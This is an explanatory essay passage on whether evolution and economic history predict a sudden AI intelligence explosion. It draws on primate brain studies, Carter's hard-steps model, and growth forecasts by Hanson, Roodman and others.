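Brain size doesn't predict the scores well. A child of two and a half has a much larger brain than an adult chimpanzee, yet the two did equally well on the physical tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which have smaller brains than apes, and found that they performed largely like apes. Ravens also do about as well as great apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. The tests may be too easy to reveal what a large brain is for, or much of the benefit of a human brain may appear only after years of learning from others. Raising a child without any culture to test the second explanation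 would be unethical.

### Did brains grow because groups did?

Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains, so a larger brain must have brought some advantage. Evans and colleagues, whose social account of intelligence appeared in the previous section, claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of the group and "not habitat difficulty". They cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whose social brain hypothesis holds that larger groups favour larger brains because each animal has to keep track of who is friends with whom and who might cheat. In the 1990s Dunbar found that primates with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. He extended the trend to humans and got a group size of about 150 people.

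In 2017 Alex DeCasien and two colleagues tested whether diet or social life better predicts brain size, using data on more than 140 primate species. They controlled for body size and for how closely the species are related, since related species may have similar brains simply because they share an ancestor. Diet predicted brain size, but several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Fruit-eaters have to remember which trees will be ripe and when, while leaves are everywhere, so fruit-eaters might benefit more from a better memory. But fruit also provides more energy than leaves, and it might merely supply the energy a large brain needs.

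We can learn little about humans in particular from comparisons like these, because no other living primate has a brain of human size. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner instead modelled how an individual would best divide its energy between growing a brain, growing a body and reproducing, given how much energy each needs and the problems it faces. The model produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies when 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological, such as finding food alone, 30 per cent involved cooperating to deal with the environment, and 10 per cent involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which is central to some versions of the social brain idea, seemed unimportant. The model shows which mix of pressures could have produced the human brain, but different assumptions about how skill depends on brain size might give a different mix.

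Key agrees that diet and ecology are important drivers of brain size in primates, but thinks they can't explain the human trend on their own. He describes a possible loop in which better tools gave hominins richer food, richer food supported a larger brain, and a larger brain allowed more complex ways of getting food. Social life may also matter among apes. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo-living Sumatran orangutans, a species that is sociable in the wild, with their more solitary Bornean relatives. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as expected if chances to learn from others favour intelligence in general.

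The second half of Evans and colleagues' claim, that the habitat didn't matter, is therefore hard to defend. The first half is partly right. Learning to hunt from one's elders is a social skill that solves an ecological problem, so both group and habitat may have mattered for humans. The habitat's role also weakens the argument from past explosions to future ones. If hominin brains grew largely because getting food was hard, larger groups of AI agents would not necessarily repeat what happened to our ancestors.

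Researchers often look for a self-reinforcing process to explain the growth of the human brain. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* compares two candidates. In one, individuals evolve to outwit rivals who are themselves evolving. In the other, a growing stock of knowledge favours brains that are better at learning, and those brains then add to the stock. Either would be a feedback loop somewhat like recursive self-improvement, but each cycle depended on births and deaths, and the brain took millions of years to triple in size. We therefore can't infer much about how fast a process will run just from knowing that it reinforces itself.

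### What does the change from apes to humans imply for AI?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats hominin evolution as evidence that modest changes to a brain can bring large returns. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. Yudkowsky argues that if extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would then favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses. Hominin brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by his figures. He infers that better "algorithms", or ways of organising the brain's work, made additional brain tissue more valuable.

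Yudkowsky concludes that greater intelligence did not require "exponential increases in computing power". If so, a machine might make large gains on existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories, and this would allow a sudden jump. He also accepts that we learn "very little quantitatively" about the returns by looking at brain size. Larger heads make childbirth harder, which may have stopped brains from growing further, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

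The evidence on diet leaves a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. If food became easier to get, selection could have favoured larger brains simply because they were easier to feed, even if their algorithms hadn't improved. Yudkowsky could reply that selection still favoured using the extra energy for brains, so extra thinking must have been useful. That is true, but it was useful in the sense of leaving more surviving children, which is a long way from inventing technology. *Homo erectus* had a larger brain than its ancestors nearly two million years ago, but stone tools stayed at or near the baseline for more than a million years afterwards, so any large returns from bigger brains in that period don't show up in the tools.

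In a 2018 essay on how fast AI might take off, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that chimpanzees evolved to survive and reproduce as chimpanzees, and that an ability to do science or pass on inventions was nearly irrelevant to that. He therefore finds it unsurprising that fairly simple changes made their relatives much better at it. He grants that if evolution had mostly been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, the gap between them and us would suggest that three times as much computing power and a little fine-tuning can transform what a mind can do.

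Dogs bred for their coats for fifty generations will probably be bad at herding sheep. If their owner starts breeding them for herding, the first few generations may improve very fast, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. A kennel that has always bred for herding has already made them, so its next generation will be only a little better than the last. Christiano thinks AI developers are like the kennel that always bred for herding. They try to make each system as useful as they can, so when a transformative system arrives, there should already be one nearly as good.

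The main question is then whether developers have neglected a very important ability, and this can be investigated. They might have, because companies improve what they can measure and sell, and an important skill could be hard to measure. A system that suddenly acquired such a skill could jump ahead, much as hominins did. Christiano's argument is a reason to expect smooth progress in the abilities developers are working on, but a much weaker reason to expect it in others. His argument also allows smooth progress to be very fast.

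Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, gives most of the credit to accumulated culture. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, he tells of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people there ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared in a particular way. The explorers had ordinary human brains but had not inherited the method, so they ground and ate the nardoo without following all the steps, grew weaker, and died. Their companion John King, whom the Yandruwandha took in, survived.

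If Henrich is right, much of what looks like a jump in individual intelligence was a jump in how well groups keep and combine what they know. Pope's argument against a sudden leap, from the previous section, would then apply to language models, which already learn from a vast written record. But AI systems might share knowledge much better than people do, by copying a skill exactly from one machine to another. Yudkowsky considers both sides. Whether better sharing would matter depends on what limits a culture's accumulation of knowledge.

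He imagines a hundred million people who each do one unit of thinking, and whose achievements depend on the largest amount of thinking that any one of them can draw on. If they share nothing, the best-informed person can draw on one unit. If 1 per cent of everyone's thinking reaches everyone else, that person can draw on about a million units, and if 99 per cent does, about 99 million. The first 1 per cent multiplies the total by about a million, while the rise from 1 to 99 per cent multiplies it by only about 99, so on these assumptions humans have already had most of the benefit of sharing.

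The answer changes if the difficulty is losing knowledge between generations. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a share $r$ of everything it has. In the long run the total $T$ satisfies $T = 1 + rT$, so $T = 1/(1-r)$. Passing on 1 per cent gives 1.01 units, 50 per cent gives 2, 90 per cent gives 10, and 99 per cent gives 100. Nearly all the gains come as $r$ approaches 1, so a slow, steady improvement in teaching could produce a long period of simple tools followed by a rapid rise, as in the stone-tool record.

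Neither calculation is a realistic model of a society, but both show that results can change suddenly without a sudden change in brains. They are also consistent with AI gaining a lot from better sharing. Yudkowsky notes that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing or speech did, which would be odd if most of the benefits of sharing had arrived with language. On Henrich's reading, a jump in AI would more likely come from many systems pooling what they learn than from one system with a better design.

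## Could the earlier steps have been predicted?

Two billion years ago, the most complicated living things on Earth were probably single cells. Ideally, an observer who wanted to know whether they would ever lead to people would have counted how many of a million similar planets had produced people. Biologists can't make that comparison, so they count how many separate times a change has happened on Earth instead.

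### Changes that happened often and changes that happened once

Some evolutionary changes have happened many times, so an observer who had seen the first few could reasonably have predicted more. Image-forming eyes evolved in perhaps 40 separate lineages, and multicellular life arose more than 40 times. Tool use and large brains also evolved in distantly related animals. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the last ancestor humans share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still developed good memories and tool use. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line split about 100 million years ago.

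Other changes seem to have happened only once. Complex cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus and make up every animal, plant and fungus, all descend from one ancestor. Only humans have accumulated technology over many generations, and even their ancestors' stone tools stayed simple for well over a million years.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould believed that if the "tape of life" were replayed, human-like intelligence would probably not evolve again. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes the debate over this view, known as contingency. The biologist Ernst Mayr noted that of roughly 50 billion species in Earth's history, only one evolved intelligence like ours. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there may be a great many routes to intelligence, so one may well succeed even if each is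 unlikely. Defenders of convergence, such as the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, emphasise how often unrelated species evolve the same solution.

Mayr's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species able to count the others will almost always find that none matches its intelligence, however easily intelligence evolves. The two camps may also be predicting different things. Convergence supports the forecast that some animal will use tools, but it gives no reason to expect that the most skilled tool user will be an African ape.

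### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found a way to learn from the timing of changes that happened only once. People appeared when Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all. It is odd that these times are so close, because the Sun's fuel supply has no obvious connection to the speed of evolution. As far as anyone knew, evolution might typically take ten million years or a million billion years to produce people.

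Carter concluded that human evolution had included at least one hard step, because people appeared late in the time the Sun allows. If intelligent life typically took far less time than that to evolve, people should have appeared much earlier. If it typically took about the same time, that would be a remarkable coincidence. If it typically took far longer, most planets would never produce intelligent life, and the few that did would probably do so late in the time their star allowed.

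A hard step is a necessary event that would eventually happen given unlimited time, but probably won't happen in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the example of rolling two sixes in a row, which is a hard step for someone who has a dozen throws but not for someone who has hundreds.

Suppose that $n$ hard steps had to happen in a fixed order, and that they all happened within a window of $T$ years. Each step has the same tiny chance of happening in any year once the previous step is complete. Every set of dates in the right order is therefore about equally likely, as if someone had dropped $n$ points at random on a line of length $T$. The points cut the line into $n+1$ pieces. Nothing favours one piece over another, so each has an average length of

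$$\frac{T}{n+1}.$$

The time between the final step and the end of the window should be about as long as the gaps between the steps, so we can use it to estimate the number of steps.

Suppose the window is 5.5 billion years long, with 4.5 billion behind us and 1 billion left before the ageing Sun makes Earth uninhabitable for complex life. Setting $5.5/(n+1) = 1$ gives $n = 4.5$, which suggests four or five hard steps about a billion years apart. Carter preferred a six-step version for a window of nearly 6 billion years. His steps were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals and people.

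The estimate is rough because it depends on a single gap, and random gaps vary a lot. The chance of finishing $n$ hard steps by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$, so among the planets that finish within the window, a fraction $(t/T)^n$ finish by time $t$. With twelve hard steps, 9 per cent of these planets would have a billion years or more left, and with one, 18 per cent would have a billion years or less left, so neither number of steps can be ruled out.

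Earth may also stay habitable for longer. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) reports that most earlier estimates gave life on land about a billion more years, but that a newer climate model gave 1.6 to 1.86 billion. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) calculates that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion. With a window of 6.3 billion years, the formula would give two or three steps. Watson (2025) also arrives at two or three in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, but because he argues that each step started changes to the whole planet that took hundreds of millions of years to finish, which leaves less time for waiting.

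The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the steps. Hanson explains why by imagining that people each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and that we hear only from those who succeed. Some locks usually take a few minutes and the hard ones take 10 or 100 hours, but in the successful attempts the hard locks all take about equally long. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that usually takes a million years would take about 12 to 18 minutes in these attempts.

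If Carter is right, someone watching Earth before a hard step should have predicted that it would not happen. That forecast would have been correct on nearly every planet like ours, and it would have failed here only because Earth was lucky.

### Improbable, or waiting for oxygen?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard four steps were: the origin of life, complex cells, sex, and human language and intelligence. They first assumed that the typical wait for each step could be anything from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, with every power of ten equally likely. Then they updated on the fossil dates, taking into account that observers can exist only on a planet where every step succeeded. Before the update, they gave an 18 per cent probability to typical waits short enough for intelligence to have more than a 1 per cent chance of evolving before Earth became uninhabitable.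 The update reduced that probability to 0.03 per cent.

The fossil dates are good evidence against short waits. If complex cells typically took a million years to evolve, they would hardly have taken two billion on Earth. But we can't tell from the dates whether the typical wait is a hundred billion years or a hundred million billion, because survivors would see the same history in either case. The probability of extremely long waits therefore depends on what the researchers assumed at the start. They calculated that in a version with three steps, capping the waits at 40 billion years would put 10 per cent of the probability on combinations of waits that give intelligence a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider such a cap unreasonably strict, but nobody knows enough about the steps to say where a cap belongs.

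Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether the steps were possible for most of Earth's history. If they were not, the steps seem slow only when timed from Earth's formation rather than from when they became possible. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Complex cells can manage with far less, but for roughly the first half of Earth's history there was probably too little even for them.

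Mills and colleagues accept that the most popular candidates for hard steps look much as Carter's model suggests. Each seems to have happened once, and they are on average 0.84 billion years apart. But a change can look unique without being improbable, because the evidence of other cases may have disappeared. Biologists long believed that the ancestors of plants and algae were the only complex cells to have turned captured bacteria into permanent structures for photosynthesis, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out.

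The first success may also prevent others. A species that fills a niche can outcompete any newcomer that starts to develop the same ability, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals. It can also change the environment that made its origin possible. Early photosynthesis, for instance, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested one version of the oxygen explanation by making their last two steps impossible until there was enough oxygen. Short waits became more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability stayed on histories in which intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of arising. That result also depends on their starting assumption, so it doesn't refute Mills and colleagues, who say only that they have a testable alternative and have not disproved Carter's model.

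Oxygen can't explain everything, though. The air has had enough oxygen for people, and for the fires that industry needs, for some 400 million years, but technology appeared only at the end of that time. Living things also produced the oxygen, and Carter argues that its rise was a hard step or the immediate result of one. If so, the timetable that Mills and colleagues describe would still depend on luck.

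If Mills and colleagues are right, an observer who knew how much oxygen each kind of life needs could have predicted roughly when complex cells and animals would become possible. Telescopes may help decide between the explanations, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

### Does our own existence show that intelligence is easy?

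People who study the evolution of intelligence can only exist on a planet where intelligence evolved. They would therefore find that it had evolved on their planet whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

A popular argument about AI, as the philosopher David Chalmers roughly puts it, is that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so people can probably produce it too, and before long. The problem is that every civilisation would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its planet, however rarely that happens. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we could rule out that intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life.

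How much our existence tells us about how easily intelligence arises depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand come into existence, and you are one of them. Some philosophers think you should favour the thousand, since you are more likely to exist if more people do. On this view, intelligence is far more likely to arise easily than with difficulty, because there would then be far more observers like us. But if you start by giving any probability to a universe with infinitely many people like you, the same reasoning makes you certain that you live in one, which many people find hard to accept.

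Others think that the toss remains fifty-fifty until you learn something more, such as your room number. On this view, our existence is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so we have to look for evidence that we weren't bound to find. The intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants is evidence of this kind, because none of them is our ancestor and people could have evolved without any of them becoming clever. It suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly sophisticated mind isn't extraordinarily hard.

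Timing is also evidence that few hard steps separate us from chimpanzees. Hard steps should be spread widely through Earth's history, so more than one is very unlikely to have happened in the six million years or so since our lines split. But one would be enough to make human-level intelligence very rare. The clever animals also all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and that inheritance might have been unusually lucky. A crow's brain might be like a chess program, which plays brilliantly but can't easily be extended to anything else.

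### What engineers can take from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom also considered whether engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached about $10^{16}$. Engineers could skip much of the work, since a lot of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, but nobody knows how much.

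Today's developers train neural networks on text that people wrote, so they start with much of what evolution and culture have already produced. They also don't have to reinvent cells or photosynthesis, because their machines run on electricity. Even if Carter is right about the early steps, most of their difficulty has little to do with building AI, with the possible exception of whatever happened in brains.

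Human brains show that a physical object weighing about 1.5 kilograms can do science. One example proves this even if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, so the selection effect doesn't weaken this part of the argument. Chalmers's "before long" is much harder to defend, because it requires separate evidence that engineers are good at finding such designs, and that evidence has to come from the record of AI research. Evolution also provides no precedent for the next step in Good's argument, because no species has ever designed a mind better than its own.

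### A step that people are aiming at

Natural selection has no goals, so an observer could not have predicted complex cells or cumulative culture by discovering plans for them. A mutation spreads if it helps its carriers leave more descendants now, and one that would be useful only in combination with ten others may disappear.

By contrast, several AI companies say openly that they want to build machines that do AI research. Observers can read their plans, see how much they spend and test each new system, which makes it much easier to predict that the companies will try. The companies can also keep a promising prototype that isn't useful yet, try again after a failure, and put thousands of people to work on the same obstacle, so evolution's pace is a poor guide to how long they will take.

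But people can pursue a goal for a very long time without reaching it. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, which no chemical process can do. Human-level AI is more promising, because brains already show that the goal is possible. The Sun likewise shows that fusion is possible, and physicists have been trying to build fusion power plants since the 1950s, but nobody has yet built a commercial one. Knowing that something is possible and that capable people want it tells us little about when they will succeed.

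Knowing someone's goal helps us even less in predicting the consequences of their actions. In 1669 the alchemist Hennig Brand boiled down a large quantity of urine, hoping to make gold, and discovered phosphorus. Anyone who knew his goal could have predicted that he would boil the urine, but not that he would discover phosphorus.

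## Does the history of growth point to another speed-up?

Economic growth has sped up at least twice in the last ten thousand years, first after people took up farming and again after they industrialised. Several researchers have tried to estimate when growth will next speed up, and by how much, by extrapolating from this record, but they disagree about the shape of the past trend. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, sees a few long periods of steady growth with shorter transitions between them. Others see a single curve that has been getting steeper all along.

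### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides two million years of world output into growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. An economy that grows exponentially at 2 per cent a year keeps growing at 2 per cent, so every doubling takes as long as the last. In Hanson's model the rate changes only when a new mode takes over.

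In a draft from May 2000, Hanson fitted three growth modes to 54 estimates of world output and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
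| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Industry starts so late because of how Hanson joined the modes. If the old mode would produce $x$ and the new one $y$, he took total output to be

$$\left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}.$$

When $a$ is 1, this is simple addition. A larger $a$ makes the changeover more abrupt, and an $a$ near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit had $a = 2.4$ for the change to farming and only 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry made better farm tools. Because the change to industry is so gradual, the world economy is still partway through it and doubles about every 15 years instead of every 6.3.

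Hanson based his forecast on the assumption that the next growth mode would resemble the earlier ones. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks. If the next mode outpaces industry by the same factor as industry outpaced farming, the economy will double every 2.3 weeks. The ratios from the two earlier transitions give 1.3 and 2.1 weeks.

To date the next change, Hanson assumed that output doubles about as many times in each mode. It doubled 7.6 times under farming and 8.9 times under hunting. Output has already doubled more times than that under industry, so these figures would have put the next change in 1976 or 1996. Animal brains doubled in size about 16 times, and if industry lasts for that many doublings, the change will come in 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the final version, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests"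 a new mode within a century.

The 54 estimates make the forecast look better supported than it is, because the predicted speed depends on only three ratios and the predicted date on only three durations. Two of those durations have already led to failed predictions. One ratio and one duration come from animal brains, and Hanson acknowledges that growth in brain size is not economic growth.

A forecaster in 1700 who applied Hanson's method to his figures for everything up to farming would have predicted a doubling time of four to six years for the next mode. That is too short, but it is much closer to today's 15 years than farming's 909 years was. If she had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting, though, she would have expected it to dominate until about the year 3200, more than a thousand years too late.

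Hanson ran a similar test himself, using only the data up to 1900. A version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted 22-fold, because it dated industry's takeover to 2060. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. But industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so neither version had to predict a mode that nobody had seen.

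Hanson's forecasts have also varied. In June 1998 he suggested in a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), that a faster mode might arrive within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), he used a theory of investment to estimate about a century and a half. Ten years later he expected growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold, with the economy doubling in "a week to a month" (quoted in Econlib 2008). Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson's shorter times seem to start from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has never reached.

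### One accelerating curve

In the rival reading, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and farming and industry are only bumps on a smooth curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the basic equation as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B},$$

where $y$ is population or output, $s$ is a constant, and $B$ measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If $B$ is 0, growth is exponential. If $B$ is 1, each doubling of $y$ takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 40 years. The following ones take 20, 10, 5 and so on, and however many there are, they all fit within 80 years. In the model, $y$ therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. The curve is a hyperbola, or close to one.

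The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason for this pattern in 1993. When people live near subsistence, extra food lets them raise more children, so a better way of growing food soon increases the population, and more people have more ideas. Every farmer can use the idea of the plough at the same time, so one invention can raise output everywhere.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses a small example to show how quickly this loop can run. An economy has one unit each of workers, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to raise each input from 1 to 2. Doubling the workers, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output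 grows ninefold, to 36.

Kremer found that over a million years the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size, as Ord summarises. He also had separate evidence from places that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the larger places should have developed more advanced technology. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and everyone on Flinders Island had died out. This supports the claim that larger populations produce more ideas, but there are only five cases, and the larger places also had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

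Roodman fitted the curve to world output since 10,000 BCE and added random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention could affect all later growth. He estimated $B$ at 0.55, so the growth rate rises by almost half each time the economy doubles. He then simulated thousands of futures from 2019 onward. In the median one, output reaches infinity in 2047, and the chance that it never does is about one in $10^{69}$. That estimate holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman doesn't think output will really become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than economists usually assume.

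The date depends heavily on the data. Roodman got 2060 when he included the million years before farming and every year since 1950, and 2041 when he kept the early data but used only one figure per decade after 1950. Using population alone, he got 2175. When he stopped his preferred series in 2000, he got 2031, so the 19 years of data after 2000 delayed the date by 16 years. With another economist's figures, also ending in 2000, he got 2022.

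Roodman also checked how well earlier data would have predicted later output. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the histories he simulated from data up to 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high. Since 1990 it has been unusually low. These errors favour Hanson's account, because we would expect them if the economy had moved to a faster mode and then stayed in it. Hanson's own comparison also favours his modes, with an average error of 1.7 per cent against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has about three, so his model should fit better whether or not it is true.

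### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of estimates of world population:

$$N = \frac{179\ \text{billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

Here $t$ is the year, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. As that date approaches, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and the population goes to infinity. The formula corresponds to a $B$ of about 1 in Roodman's equation. The authors were partly joking. The date is a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday.

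| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2026 (January) | 205 | 8.3 |

The formula's population forecast held up fairly well for 35 years. The real population was ahead of it in 1975 and almost exactly on it in 1995. But by then the formula required growth of about 3.1 per cent a year, and the real rate was about half that. According to Roodman, population growth had peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and fallen ever since. Anyone who checked only the total population in 1995 would have thought the forecast was still working, about a quarter of a century after growth began to slow.

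It failed because people who became richer stopped having more children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. One explanation is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Roodman worked, published a report that uses this change to explain why growth stopped accelerating. Higher output no longer led to more workers, and more capital and better technology alone weren't enough to keep growth speeding up.

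If a growth model reaches infinity at some date, something will have to change before then, but the model doesn't show what. Ord points out that a hyperbola can still be a good model over a wide range before it fails. World population stopped following its hyperbola before reaching six billion, and its growth slowed. The change could also be a collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output shot upward and then fell to almost nothing.

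### How good are the ancient numbers?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that estimates of ancient populations are too unreliable to show whether growth was speeding up steadily, and that much of the apparent fit to a smooth curve comes from the industrial era, when growth certainly sped up. A long period of slow growth followed by one sharp break could produce similar results.

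Roodman's account of his sources gives good reasons to worry about the data. His figure for world output in 10,000 BCE, 1.6 billion dollars, is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed 400 dollars each. For many later dates, he assumed that income had risen in step with population. His ancient output figures are therefore mostly population figures converted to dollars, and can't independently confirm Kremer's result. Most of the population figures come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other scholars give similar figures, but largely because they have copied and adjusted one another's. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, also found that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it used the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates, as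 Hanson mostly did.

A more specific problem for Hanson's hunting mode is that one of its few early data points may be wrong. It is an estimate of half a million people about 750,000 years ago, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the area and population density in that paper and got 9.65 million. Weiss agreed that the paper probably contained a mistake. If the density was wrong, half a million may still be about right. But if there were 9.65 million people, that was more than twice as many as in 10,000 BCE, and the hunting mode was not a period of steady growth.

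Roodman tested how much such errors matter by raising all the ancient figures together, by up to a factor of 2.7, and then lowering them together. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. That is reassuring if the errors all run in the same direction, but they probably don't. If the figure for 5000 BCE is too low and the figure for 1 CE is too high, steady growth will look like acceleration, and his test would not detect it.

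Archaeology might help where population estimates can't. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on early periods are "pretty poor", but argues that archaeology supports his model. The model implies that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that supposedly sudden changes, such as the rise of farming villages, had long histories. This is evidence against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but it doesn't help us choose between Hanson's model and Kremer's, since Kremer's single smooth curve also implies gradual change.

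### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil extends a different record, the amount of computation a thousand dollars could buy. His 2005 book plots it from 1900 onward, through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. The amount doubled about every three years early in the century and about every year near its end. He attributes this to a "law of accelerating returns", by which each generation of technology helps to build the next. He extends the curve to date the singularity to 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was when he wrote.

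Unlike his milestones, these are real measurements, but they measure only how cheap computation is. Forecasting intelligence from them requires a further assumption about what people will be able to do with that computation.

Modis, who had merged the lists of milestones, thought the dates were too rough for Kurzweil's use of them. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he also argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Bacteria in a dish multiply at a steady rate until food runs short, and then level off in an S-curve. In the simplest S-curve, when the bacteria have reached 1 per cent of their final number, their growth rate is only 1 per cent below what it would be with unlimited food. That difference is too small to see in the early data. Modis thought that history was near the middle of such a curve, so great changes would soon become less frequent.

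His general point is right, but his own forecast has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, because he fitted it to the same milestones. It is also almost impossible to estimate the height of an S-curve's ceiling from early data. If the ceiling is far above the current level, progress could speed up enormously before it levels off.

### Would AI be the cause?

Even accounts of growth that have no accelerating curve include changes in the growth rate. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that productivity rises by about the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Productivity that starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than the exponential one. Yet Philippon finds that the yearly amount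 itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, but two centuries of steady growth in one country are weak evidence that world growth can never speed up again.

The record is much less useful for predicting when growth will speed up again. The dates from Hanson's and Roodman's calculations run from 1976 to 2175, depending on the doublings or data used. The record also gives no evidence about the cause, because none of the series contains information about AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that another great speed-up would need a remarkable new tool, and that human-level machine intelligence "would do nicely". He was choosing a plausible candidate, and the growth modes would look the same if the tool were something else.

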